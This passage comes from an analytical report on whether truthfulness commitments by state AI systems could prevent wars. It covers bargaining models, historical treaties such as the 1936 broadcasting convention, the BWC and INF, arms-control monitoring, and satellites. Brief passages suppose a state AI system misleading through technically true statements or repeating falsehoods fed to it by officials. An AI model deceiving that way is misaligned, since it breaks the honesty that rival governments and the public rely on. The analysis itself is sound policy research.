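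Powell's historical case is the run-up to the Second World War. Britain was deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, and its growing concessions fit the idea that it was trying to find out what would satisfy him. But war came as the uncertainty shrank. A few days before it began, the British Foreign Secretary, Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he did not see "any way of accommodating him". A truthful account of Hitler's aims in 1938 might have led Britain to rearm or fight sooner, but it would hardly have produced a settlement. Powell also cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, the two sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well, so ignorance doesn't explain why such a war continues, even if it may explain why it started.

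### What a mediator gains by keeping secrets

Even where a lasting deal exists, telling the rival everything may be a poor way to reach it. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, compare direct talks with talks through a mediator who meets each side privately. In their model, each state is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Each can lie about its strength and can reject a proposed settlement and fight. The mediator has no army, no money and no information of its own.

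In one case that fits their assumptions, each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, the strait is worth 100, and war destroys 20 of that value. A strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, and equally matched states each win half the time. War is then worth an average of 64 to a strong state facing a weak one, 16 to the weak state, and 40 to each state when they are equally matched.

In direct talks, a weak state that admits its weakness to a strong one gets 36, because the strong one will not settle for less than 64. The weak state would rather claim to be strong unless that claim is risky. In the best truthful equilibrium, talks break down into war 82% of the time when both sides claim to be strong. This risk deters weak states from lying, but the states that fight are the strong ones that told the truth. About 21% of all disputes end in war.

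The mediator can reduce the risk of war by sometimes hiding a state's weakness. When one state is strong and the other weak, it recommends 64 for the strong state and 36 for the weak one about 69% of the time, and an equal split the rest of the time. It also recommends an equal split to two strong states, unless it walks away. A strong state offered an equal split therefore cannot tell whether its rival is strong or weak. It puts the chance of a weak rival at 5 in 12, which makes war worth exactly 50 to it, so it accepts. A weak state that admits its weakness now gets about 40 on average against a strong rival, instead of 36, so a smaller risk of war is enough to keep it honest. The mediator walks away from 57% of pairs of strong states, and only 14% of disputes end in war.

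Hörner and colleagues prove that a mediator who cannot enforce a settlement prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can. Mediation has an advantage over direct talks when war is very costly, or when strong states are neither too rare nor too common. For this advantage to hold, the mediator must be willing to walk away and let two strong states fight, which a human diplomat might find hard. The states' hidden information must also concern their strength. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no such advantage when each state's secret was its cost of war, so a mediator may help less in disputes about resolve.

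The wars in the example happen only because something has to deter lying, so the example is not an argument against truthfulness. If neither state's system could lie, the states could tell each other everything. Strong states would then take 64 from weak ones, equals would split evenly, and nobody would fight.

Confidentiality would still affect the terms. Suppose both systems are truthful and report to a confidential mediator. The mediator never has to walk away, and it can recommend an equal split in up to about 71% of disputes between a strong state and a weak one before strong states start to refuse. At that rate, the weak state averages 46 in such disputes, compared with 36 under open disclosure, and there is still no war. The mediator would not have to say anything false, since a recommended split is not a claim about anyone's army. A government that worries about what it would lose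 by revealing the truth could reasonably prefer this version of the agreement.

### Truth and the decision to arm

These models treat each side's army as fixed. But governments decide years in advance how much to spend on their armies, based partly on what a strong army would gain them in a dispute. An agreement that makes military strength easier to prove may also make that strength more valuable.

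The strait model shows this if the responder can choose its army. Suppose that before the dispute it can secretly build a strong army for 15, or keep its weak one for nothing. If it always built the strong army, the proposer would always offer 50, so the responder could save the 15 and still receive 50. If it never built one, the proposer would always offer 20, and the responder would gain by building one. In the stable outcome, the responder arms 60% of the time, the proposer offers 20 half the time and 50 the other half, and they fight in 30% of disputes. War damage averages 6 per dispute and spending on arms averages 9, for a total loss of 15.

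With a truthful system, a strong army raises the offer from 20 to 50 every time, so the responder always builds one. The wars stop, and the average dispute costs 15 in arms. Neither state is any better off than before, because the extra spending on arms has used up everything that they saved by not fighting. The same happens at any price between 0 and 30. (Such an exact balance is a feature of this simple game, and real states would probably not see one. The wars would also have killed people whom the model counts only as lost value.)

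How the states share the truth affects how strongly they want to arm. In the mediation example, with truthful systems and open disclosure, a strong state averages 57 across its possible rivals and a weak one averages 43, so strength is worth 14. If the systems report to the confidential mediator instead, the averages can be as close as 52 and 48, so strength is worth only 4. Keeping weakness secret therefore reduces the incentive to arm, as well as making the agreement easier for weak states to accept. Limiting the armies would address the problem more directly.

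### Disclosure with strings attached

Conditional programs like those of DiGiovanni and Clifton matter most when a rival could exploit what it learns. An earlier version of their work, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), solves their example of the country with a weak spot, and the solution fits the strait closely.

Suppose the strong responder's fuel depot is in one of two harbours. A surprise raid on the right harbour would add 8 to the proposer's payoff and take 15 from the responder's. A raid on the wrong one would take 12 from the proposer's, so the proposer will not raid on a guess. If the responder let inspectors see everything, the proposer would offer it 50 and then raid the depot, leaving the responder with 35. The responder therefore keeps the inspectors out and fights, which gets it 50.

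With conditional disclosure, the responder's program discloses its information only if the proposer's program is bound to offer 60 and to leave the depot alone. The responder then gets 60 instead of 50, and the proposer gets 40 instead of the 30 it would get from war. The conditions matter only because inspectors see the responder's strength and its weak spot at the same time. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a country that could prove its strength without exposing its weak spot would do so unconditionally.

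Under the 2023 theorem, if false disclosure is impossible, any settlement that meets two conditions is an equilibrium of some pair of programs. The settlement must be feasible, meaning that the players could bring it about by some way of acting on the facts. It must also be interim individually rational, meaning that each player, knowing its own secrets but not the other's, expects at least as much as it could get if the other kept its own secrets hidden and did its worst.

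The second condition is weaker than it sounds. In the war-prone dispute, where the chance of a strong responder is 0.4, the worst the responder can do to the proposer is refuse every offer, which leaves the proposer with 48 on average. If the two sides split equally what they save by avoiding war, the proposer averages 58, so this settlement meets the condition. But the proposer could average 60 by gambling against an ordinary responder. It accepts 58 only because the responder's program would otherwise fight, even if its army were weak and the offer acceptable. Peace in this case therefore depends on a machine that would carry out a ruinous threat, as well as on one that tells the truth.

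The theorem therefore requires far more than a promise not to lie, because the two states' programs have to control the settlement and the punishment as well as the disclosure. Programs that could also bind later governments would solve Powell's problem, because the rising state's program could guarantee its rival 60 a year for as long as the program ran. Few governments would give a program that much control over their foreign policy. Both sides must also agree in advance on which of the many efficient settlements to aim for, since the theorem does not specify which one.

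DiGiovanni and Clifton make the programs more practical in one respect. Two programs that each wait to see what the other will do could simulate each other for ever. Their programs therefore cooperate outright with a small probability, and otherwise cooperate only if the counterpart does. A shared random signal makes both programs cooperate outright at the same moments, so the simulation always ends. This leaves a small chance that a cheat will exploit one of those moments. To protect secrets in the code, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both programs in a sealed environment, where they can read each other but report only the agreed results. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the environment deletes its contents. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that requiring agents to reveal their source code or commitment strategies may be impractical,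 and that separately built commitments may be incompatible. Both problems would be especially hard for rival states, whose systems would come from different companies and secret programmes.

### When doubt protects the weaker side

Staying silent about a harmful truth can fail to protect a state, as a game in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows. Most of the paper concerns whether an AI system can give public advice that helps defenders without helping attackers. The game, near the end, involves an AI system that can prove to everyone whether a defender is strong or weak. The system acts only in the defender's interest, yet having it leaves the defender much worse off.

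The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. Each cell of the table gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's.

| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 and −2 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
| Weak | −10 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 0 |

Without the AI system, the attacker does not know whether the defender is strong or weak. On average, a major attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker, a minor attack 1.5, and no attack 1, so it makes a minor attack. Either type of defender then gets 2.

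When the AI system is present and the defender is strong, the system proves that strength, so the attacker stays at home and the defender gets 3 instead of 2. But because a strong defender's system would have sent this proof, the attacker treats the lack of a signal as proof of weakness and makes a major attack. A weak defender then gets −10, which brings the defender's average payoff to −3.5. The system cannot prevent the attack by falsely signaling strength, because its signals are verifiable.

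The defender would get its 2 back if its system could commit beforehand to saying nothing about the defender's strength, whether the defender is strong or weak. Without that commitment, a strong defender's system always has a reason to speak. So a truthfulness agreement that only lets systems decline each question as it comes may not be enough. The states would need to list in advance the subjects on which their systems will always be silent, and strong states would have to stick to the list even when speaking would help them.

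The harm depends on how likely the attacker already thinks it is that the defender is strong. With the same payoffs, the system helps only if that chance is below 1 in 4, because the attacker would then have made a major attack anyway and the system spares the strong defender from it. Above that level, the attacker would have held back out of doubt, and the system removes that doubt. The strait's safe disputes are similar, since the proposer concedes because the responder might be strong. But there, truthfulness only shifted 9 from one side to the other. In this game, it starts major attacks that would not otherwise have happened, and the two players' combined payoff falls from 3.5 to −1.

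One reason for the difference is that the players in this game cannot bargain. Once the attacker knows that the defender is weak, both would prefer a deal in which the defender pays the attacker, say, 5 not to attack. The defender would then end up with −2 instead of −10, and the attacker with 5 instead of 3. States can often make such deals, and where they can, the example overstates the danger. It is more realistic where the attacker could take the payment and then attack anyway.

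Whether states stay silent also depends on what a strong one gains by speaking. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which the party with a secret does no better when the other side knows the secret than when it doesn't. The responder in the strait dispute is in this position, since a strong one gets 50 either way and has no pressing reason to speak. Even so, the paper finds that a party able to disclose hard evidence may end up worse off, in some equilibria, than one that cannot. If the proposer shared the savings from peace, as in the fairer version of the model, a strong responder would get 60 by speaking in a safe dispute, and a weak one could no longer conceal its weakness by staying silent.

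Mattsson and colleagues also show that a state can be worse off when its rival knows it is well informed, even if nobody else hears what it learns. In another of their games, a defender can guess between two possibilities or decline to guess. Without help it declines, and the attacker's response leaves the defender with a payoff of 3. If a private adviser tells the defender the answer, it will guess correctly, and the attacker, expecting this, switches to a move that leaves the defender with 2. Under a truthfulness agreement, each state knows that its rival is receiving true answers and may change its plans accordingly.

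### Which wars truth could prevent

Truth is most likely to bring peace when both governments want peace and each doubts that the other does. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, model this as a game in which each state either holds back or acts aggressively. A "bad" state is always aggressive. A normal state gets 1 if both hold back and 0 if both are aggressive. It loses *l* if it holds back while its rival is aggressive, and gets *g*, which is less than 1, if it is aggressive while its rival holds back. A normal state therefore holds back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is at least *l*/(1 + *l* − *g*). If *l* is 2 and *g* is 0.5, that threshold is 80%, so two normal states will fight, even though both prefer peace, when each thinks the chance that the other is bad is above 20%.

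This war is avoided if each state's system can truthfully say that its government will hold back if the other does. A bad government's system could not truthfully say this, and its silence would show that the government is bad, but that only helps the normal state protect itself. Disclosure between two peaceful states does not expose either to a worse bargain, because they want the same outcome.

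Truthful systems could also help with the other two problems that Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish. Misperception is seeing the rival's action wrongly, as when a patrol boat fires by accident and the other side takes it for an attack. Misunderstanding is not knowing what the rival thinks it saw. One state's system could ask the other's whether anyone ordered the shot, and describe how the shot looked to its own side. The answer would be only as accurate as the government's knowledge of what its boat did. Reducing such errors may not be enough, because one error can start a long cycle of retaliation. Earlier work by Kydd suggested that tragic wars between peaceful states should become a small share of conflicts as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that in a repeated game, such wars can remain quite likely even as the chance of misperception approaches zero.

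In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025), each generation of one group can send the other a costly private reassurance, although bad groups can imitate it. These messages make conflict less likely to start but do not shorten it once it starts. If messages sometimes leak, one public failure can convince later generations that reconciliation is hopeless and make conflict permanent. Truthful systems would remove the imitation, but a leaked record of a failed exchange could still harden opinion on both sides.

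In theory, a truthfulness commitment could prevent wars that begin because one side misjudges the other's strength or resolve, and wars between peaceful states that fear each other, but only if there is a settlement that both sides would still want to keep after learning the facts. The commitment could not prevent wars driven by a large and rapid shift in power, by the advantage of striking first, or by disputes over something that makes its holder stronger. It also could not satisfy a government whose demands its rival would rather fight than meet. And it could cause some wars, by exposing a weakness that a rival had been too unsure of to exploit or by alerting a declining state to its rival's rise.

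## Past agreements that required states to tell each other the truth

Governments promised each other to avoid false statements or to give true accounts of their weapons long before they had AI systems. Three of these agreements left a useful record: a 1936 treaty on radio, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, and the 1987 treaty that abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles. The radio treaty is the closest to a mutual truthfulness commitment because it regulated speech directly. The other two limited weapons, and the states exchanged declarations mainly to show that they were keeping to the limits.

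### The broadcasting convention of 1936

On 23 September 1936, delegates of 28 states signed a treaty in Geneva about what radio stations on their territory could transmit. Article 3 of the treaty, the League of Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937), required each state to stop any transmission likely to harm good international understanding through statements whose incorrectness "is or ought to be known to the persons responsible for the broadcast". Article 4 added that stations, especially in a crisis, were to broadcast news of international relations only after the people responsible had verified it by every means in their power.

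The words "ought to be known" have much the same effect as the negligent-falsehood standard. Under either rule, a speaker who never checked a claim is at fault even if he believed it. But Evans and colleagues compare a statement with what AI systems of the day should have recognised, while the test under the convention was what the station's own staff should have known. The staff might therefore have been blameless if a ministry had given them a plausible lie to broadcast.

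The rest of article 3 partly closed that gap. If a station broadcast an incorrect statement likely to harm international understanding, the state had to ensure that the station corrected it as soon as possible, even if the error came to light only after the broadcast. This duty applied even when no one was at fault, so a government could issue a correction without admitting that anyone had lied. But it covered only statements likely to damage relations, so a reassuring falsehood, such as a denial that troops were gathering at a border, arguably fell outside it.

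The convention made governments responsible for private broadcasters as well as their own. Governments had to include suitable clauses in the charters and licences of independent stations. A truthfulness agreement would similarly make a state responsible for AI systems built by private companies.

The convention provided for no inspectors. They were hardly needed to detect the statements themselves, since anyone with a good receiver could listen to a foreign station, but proving a statement false was harder. States that could not settle a dispute by diplomacy were to take it to arbitration or to an international court. Several signatories wanted quicker remedies. Belgium declared that the convention did not affect any right it had to jam improper broadcasts. Spain, by then in civil war, reserved the right to stop propaganda that broke the convention and threatened order at home "by all possible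 means" if the agreed procedure was too slow. The Soviet Union reserved the right to retaliate in kind while a dispute was pending. It also refused to accept formal obligations to states with which it had no diplomatic relations, reasonably arguing that such states would find it hard to check information or settle a dispute.

The states whose broadcasts most needed restraining did not join the convention. *In Cause of Peace* (1936), in the *Evening Star*, reported that Italy took a prominent part in the talks but withdrew before the signing, and that Hungary did not sign either. The convention entered into force on 2 April 1938, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. By the outbreak of war the following year, Britain, France and about 18 other states had ratified or joined it. Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States had not, and the Soviet Union had signed without ratifying.

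Grandin (1939), in *The Political Use of the Radio*, observed that broadcasting often incited hatred instead of promoting peace. On 31 August of that year, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a message in Polish. Germany used this and other staged incidents as a pretext for invading Poland the next day. The pretext did not keep Britain and France out of the war, but direct testimony about the fraud came only in 1945, when one of the men, Alfred Naujocks, described it in an affidavit for the Nuremberg trial. The broadcast did not breach the 1936 League of Nations convention on broadcasting, because Germany had not joined it.

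The convention remained in force after the League dissolved. In a resolution, the UN General Assembly called it an important element in the field of freedom of information. In the 1980s, Soviet bloc states joined the convention and several Western states left. The Soviet Union's ratification took effect in 1983, and Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany joined the next year. All four refused to let another state take them to arbitration or court without their consent, and the Soviet Union also claimed the right to take any measures to protect its interests. Between 1982 and 1985, the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice that they were leaving. France said its 1982 broadcasting law appeared to be incompatible with the convention.

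A government would find it easier to guarantee the accuracy of an AI system that speaks only on its behalf than that of radio stations it no longer controls. The absence of Germany and Italy is a more serious precedent, because a truthfulness agreement would also do little good if the states most inclined to bluff declined to sign.

### Biopreparat and the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were all parties from the start. A state that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1986 the parties agreed to send each other yearly declarations about their high-containment laboratories and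 any unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they agreed to declare past weapons programmes too. These declarations were political commitments that the treaty did not require.

The convention still has no standing body of inspectors. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) attributes this partly to the technology. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Politics also played a part, including quarrels over export controls and biodefence research.

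The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat for more than a decade. The yearly declarations that the Soviet government sent from 1987 also left out the weapons work.

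American officials had suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk since 1980 but could not prove it. The decisive evidence about Biopreparat came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme's existence in 1992. The Soviet Union had by then deceived the other parties for most of the 17 years since the treaty came into force.

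Lying allowed the Soviet Union to keep and improve biological weapons that the United States had given up when President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. It did not help the Soviet Union bargain, because a rival cannot yield to a threat it does not know about. The deception was closer to the one in Slantchev's model, where a strong state pretends to be weak so that its strength will be a surprise in war.

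The United States and Britain stayed in the convention after learning from Pasechnik that the Soviet Union was lying, whereas in the strait model a state that catches its rival lying ends the agreement. They kept his evidence to themselves and pressed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in private. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to expose violations because it wants to protect negotiations. The complaint fits the handling of Pasechnik's evidence better than that of Sverdlovsk, which the United States raised publicly in 1980. There was also a better reason for restraint, since leaving the convention would have released the Soviet Union from it too, just as Gorbachev's government was becoming easier to deal with. A government that expects such restraint from its rival has less to fear from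 being caught than the model assumes.

### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers, with numbers and locations, and updated the list every six months. Inspectors visited the listed sites to check the lists. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

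The inspections took years to negotiate. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that satellites could watch missiles in fixed silos but could not reliably follow these smaller ones, which travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, believing that inspectors would look for weaknesses in its other weapons. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

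In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders came to suspect that their generals were resisting inspections less to protect secrets than to cover up waste and incompetence.

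The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and named the missile in 2017. Russia denied any breach. It eventually acknowledged that the missile existed but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres, just below the 500 kilometres at which the ban began.

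In November 2018 the US Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, described how Russia had disguised its missile tests. It first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land, and then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile that could fly a banned distance. A state AI system could mislead in the same way without stating anything false.

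If the American account is right, Russia gained a type of missile that its rival had renounced, and hid it from the public for several years. The treaty lasted about a decade after the first tests, until the United States withdrew in August 2019. Russia has never admitted a violation, and has accused the United States of breaking the treaty with launchers in Romania. The treaty's commission discussed the 9M729 in 2016 and 2017 without settling the matter. The United States kept most of its intelligence secret, so outsiders could not fully check the charge. The two governments could not agree even on a missile's range, which is far easier to check than a claim about resolve.

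The deception under both weapons treaties made a state look weaker than it was, whereas a bluff in a crisis makes a state look stronger and works only if the rival hears it. The two cases are therefore better evidence about how long a state can hide a forbidden weapon than about how long it can pretend to have an army that does not exist.

### Monitoring that exposes the monitored state

Coe and Vaynman see the dispute over INF inspections as one example of a general problem that they think explains most of why arms control is so rare. A state that worries about cheating wants to see more of its rival's territory. But the more it sees, the more it may learn that would help it win a war. If the access needed to detect cheating would also leave the inspected state open to attack, no level of access will satisfy both sides, and they arm instead.

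Arms control poses a puzzle very like Fearon's puzzle about war. Arming costs money, and two states could save that money by agreeing at once on the settlement that their armies would eventually have produced. The fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they don't. A state can show whether it is building missiles more easily than whether it is willing to fight, because it could let its rival look everywhere.

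In their model, one state may secretly try to arm, and the other may respond with war or a build-up of its own. The first state will keep an agreement not to arm if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here *k* is the cost of trying to arm for one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *G* is how much more success is worth than being caught and punished. τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total that the agreement saves the two states, all of which the rival could offer as a reward for good behaviour. As before, δ is the weight on the next period. The left side is the reward that the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The condition has the same logic as the one that keeps a state truthful in the strait model.

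Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 3 and succeeds 10% of the time, that success is worth 100, that the agreement saves 20, and that δ is 0.95. The rival must then detect at least 27% of attempts in each period. If success is worth 200, the rival must detect at least 82%. The states need inspectors only if spies and satellites can't detect that share of attempts on their own, in which case the state that might arm has to open itself to monitoring.

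Coe and Vaynman show that if opening up to monitoring did no military harm, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of cheating immediately and respond exactly as it would have with no agreement. Signing would therefore leave the rival no worse off militarily, and both states would save the cost of arming.

Inspections usually do some harm, so the agreement has to meet a second requirement. The inspecting state could gain by exploiting what it has learned, and the other state could gain by shutting out the inspectors and arming. If these two gains add up to more than peace is worth, at least one of the states will break the agreement. A range of arrangements may meet both requirements when access reveals very little beyond the forbidden activity, but there may be none that do when the activity shares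 a site with other military secrets.

### Iraq, the interwar talks and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected years later. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003.

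Iraq obstructed inspectors anyway. To be certain that the programmes were over, the inspectors would have had to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide serious weapons work, and question his Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes. That office also protected Saddam's life, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, cite captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

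In December 2002 Iraq sent the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages, maintaining that it had no banned weapons. That central claim was true, but because Iraq had lied before, it had no way to make others believe it. A truthful AI system might have confirmed the claim without inspectors entering Saddam Hussein's palaces, but the United States would have wanted to examine the system and the records it relied on. Saddam might well have objected to this for the same reasons he objected to other inspections.

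Between the world wars, the great powers faced a milder version of the problem. They agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, so the British Admiralty was confident it would learn of any major violation. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces. A state could expand its army quickly with conscripts, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have distinguished military from civilian production, as they had in Germany after 1919, but Britain would not accept inspections on its own soil.

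Britain's main fear was that inspectors would discover how dangerously low its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Truthful answers from a British AI system would also have revealed the shortage, to allies and rivals alike, unless the system had refused to discuss the stocks, and France might have guessed why it refused.

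Officials on both sides of the Cold War recognised the trade-off between verification and secrecy early. In 1951 the CIA reported that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase the risk of revealing American secrets. Negotiations in 1964 to freeze strategic forces failed, while the similar SALT I talks later succeeded because satellites could by then do much of the monitoring. Daley adds the case of the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than technical findings. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the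 only kind that needed such inspections.

The cases support the theory well in that governments in very different periods, with very different weapons, recorded the same worry. They are weaker evidence of how often the worry was decisive, because officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always cite security as their reason, as the Soviet generals seem to have done over INF. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, but the trade-off could have caused a much smaller share.

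In theory, an independent monitor that reported only whether a state was complying would remove the trade-off, provided that both sides trusted it to keep their secrets and report any cheating it found. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq is one reason a government might hesitate to trust such a monitor. Truthful statements have a similar advantage, because a yes-or-no answer can reveal much less than an inspection. But Coe and Vaynman consider voluntary reports risky too, since a rival may infer more from them than the state meant to disclose.

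### Satellites and serious disputes

Satellites let a state check some of its rival's claims without permission. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were mass-producing long-range missiles, and many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. In 1961 satellite photographs helped American analysts establish that it had only a few launchers. That October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far stronger. The bluff had lasted about four years, and it ended without a defector or an inspection. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that American and Soviet military satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence.

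*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021), a statistical study, suggests that the effect reached beyond the superpowers. It examined pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that military disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was especially strong when both had them. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke report that the finding holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

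Their explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks difficult. Most spying works only while it is secret, because a state that discovers a spy can expel him and change its plans, but a state usually cannot stop a satellite from passing overhead, even if it knows about it. Would-be attackers therefore know their preparations are visible, and defenders have less reason to strike first out of fear. When both sides can see that one has an advantage, that advantage also tends to affect the terms of a settlement instead of starting a war.

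This is a different mechanism from believing a rival's words, so the study supports a truthfulness agreement only indirectly. It does suggest that states fight fewer serious wars when they know more about each other's forces. The study is also observational. Relatively few states had such satellites, and many of those were rich or had nuclear weapons, so statistical adjustments may not fully separate the effect of the satellites from the effects of wealth or nuclear weapons.

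One objection is that states hide more when they are watched. In a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, even states that begin with nothing to hide may choose to create uncertainty, for instance by arming unpredictably and keeping particular programmes secret. A satellite can photograph a tank division but not a hacking tool or a cabinet discussion, so a watched state could put more effort into weapons that satellites can't see. Early and Gartzke's result partly answers the objection, because it measures what happened after states had the chance to adapt. If they had hidden enough to cancel the benefit, the satellites should have made no difference to serious disputes.

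The objection applies more strongly to a truthfulness agreement. A state can hardly hide an armoured division from every satellite, but it could easily have its ambassadors tell the lies that its AI system was no longer allowed to tell.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a hard test of the idea that visibility discourages attack. Shortly before it, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that satellites had forced Russia to acknowledge the troops gathering at the border. President Putin still denied that the troops were preparing to invade. Early and Gartzke thought the size of an invasion without surprise might make him hesitate, but they allowed that he might be contemplating one.

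One war does not overturn a statistical tendency, but this one shows that knowing a rival's forces may reveal little about its intentions, as Early and Gartzke also acknowledged. A Russian AI system that knew of the plan and was bound to tell the truth could not have repeated the denial. It could have refused to answer, but the refusal would have been informative because almost everyone could already see the troops. It is more doubtful that a truthful system would have prevented the war, since there may have been no terms that both sides preferred to fighting.

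### Which Soviet signals Washington believed

Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min (2019) studied how the White House judged Soviet resolve during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force Western troops out of the city. They used statistical methods to compare how much Soviet public statements, private statements and material actions influenced those judgments, drawing on more than 18,000 declassified documents that recorded the statements and the White House's assessments.

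Actions influenced the White House more than words did, and private statements influenced it more than public ones, which were noisier and so harder to interpret. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite this as evidence that officials often find private statements more credible. This is slightly surprising, because a leader who threatens war in public risks humiliation if he backs down, and many theorists expected that risk to make public threats more convincing.

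The ranking is mildly encouraging for a truthfulness agreement, since state AI systems would mostly talk to foreign governments in private. But even private statements persuaded Washington less than material actions did, which indicates how much more credible an agreement would have to make them.

The study measures what American officials believed, which may have differed from what Soviet leaders intended. Officials who trust private messages more are easier to deceive with them. The documents also come from a single long crisis between two governments that had years of practice interpreting each other's behaviour. A small state in its first dispute with a neighbour might judge messages differently.

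### What changes when a machine makes the statement

Insiders revealed several of these lies. Pasechnik, Saddam's son-in-law and Naujocks each knew the truth because the deception required many people. A government might need far fewer people to make an AI system lie. A handful of officials could control the files it reads, and the engineers who maintained it might never learn that the files were false. If so, a defector would be less likely than the Soviet case suggests. However, an inspector could ask a copy of the system the same question thousands of times, which would be impossible with a human official.

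Historians can learn little from the lengths of these deceptions about how often treaty declarations are false, because they can count only the lies that somebody exposed or admitted. A government that lied successfully and then destroyed the evidence would appear to have been honest.

Declarations about missiles and laboratories also differ from the statements a state's AI system would have to make. Officials prepare declarations over weeks or months, mostly about objects that an inspector could visit. In a crisis, an AI system might make hundreds of statements in a day, including some about what its government would do if a ship crossed a line. None of the treaties tested whether states could keep such statements accurate, or whether a rival would rely on them for its security.

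An AI system may also state a falsehood that nobody in its government ordered or wanted. In the Soviet case, and in the American account of the 9M729, the government knew what it was hiding, so a discovered falsehood was good evidence of bad faith. A false statement from a machine would be weaker evidence, and a rival that treated every error as a lie could end a useful agreement by mistake. The radio convention comes closest to addressing this problem because it requires states to correct harmful errors no matter who was to blame. But a correction the next morning may be soon enough for a news broadcast and still come too late for a navy that has already been ordered to fire.

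## Crisis simulations in which AI models speak for states

Simulations give some idea of how an AI system would speak for a state in a fast-moving crisis, which old treaties cannot show. Researchers assign language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to play rival governments, and record what the models announce and what they then do. In most of these simulations, nothing requires the models to tell the truth.

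### A nuclear crisis between three models

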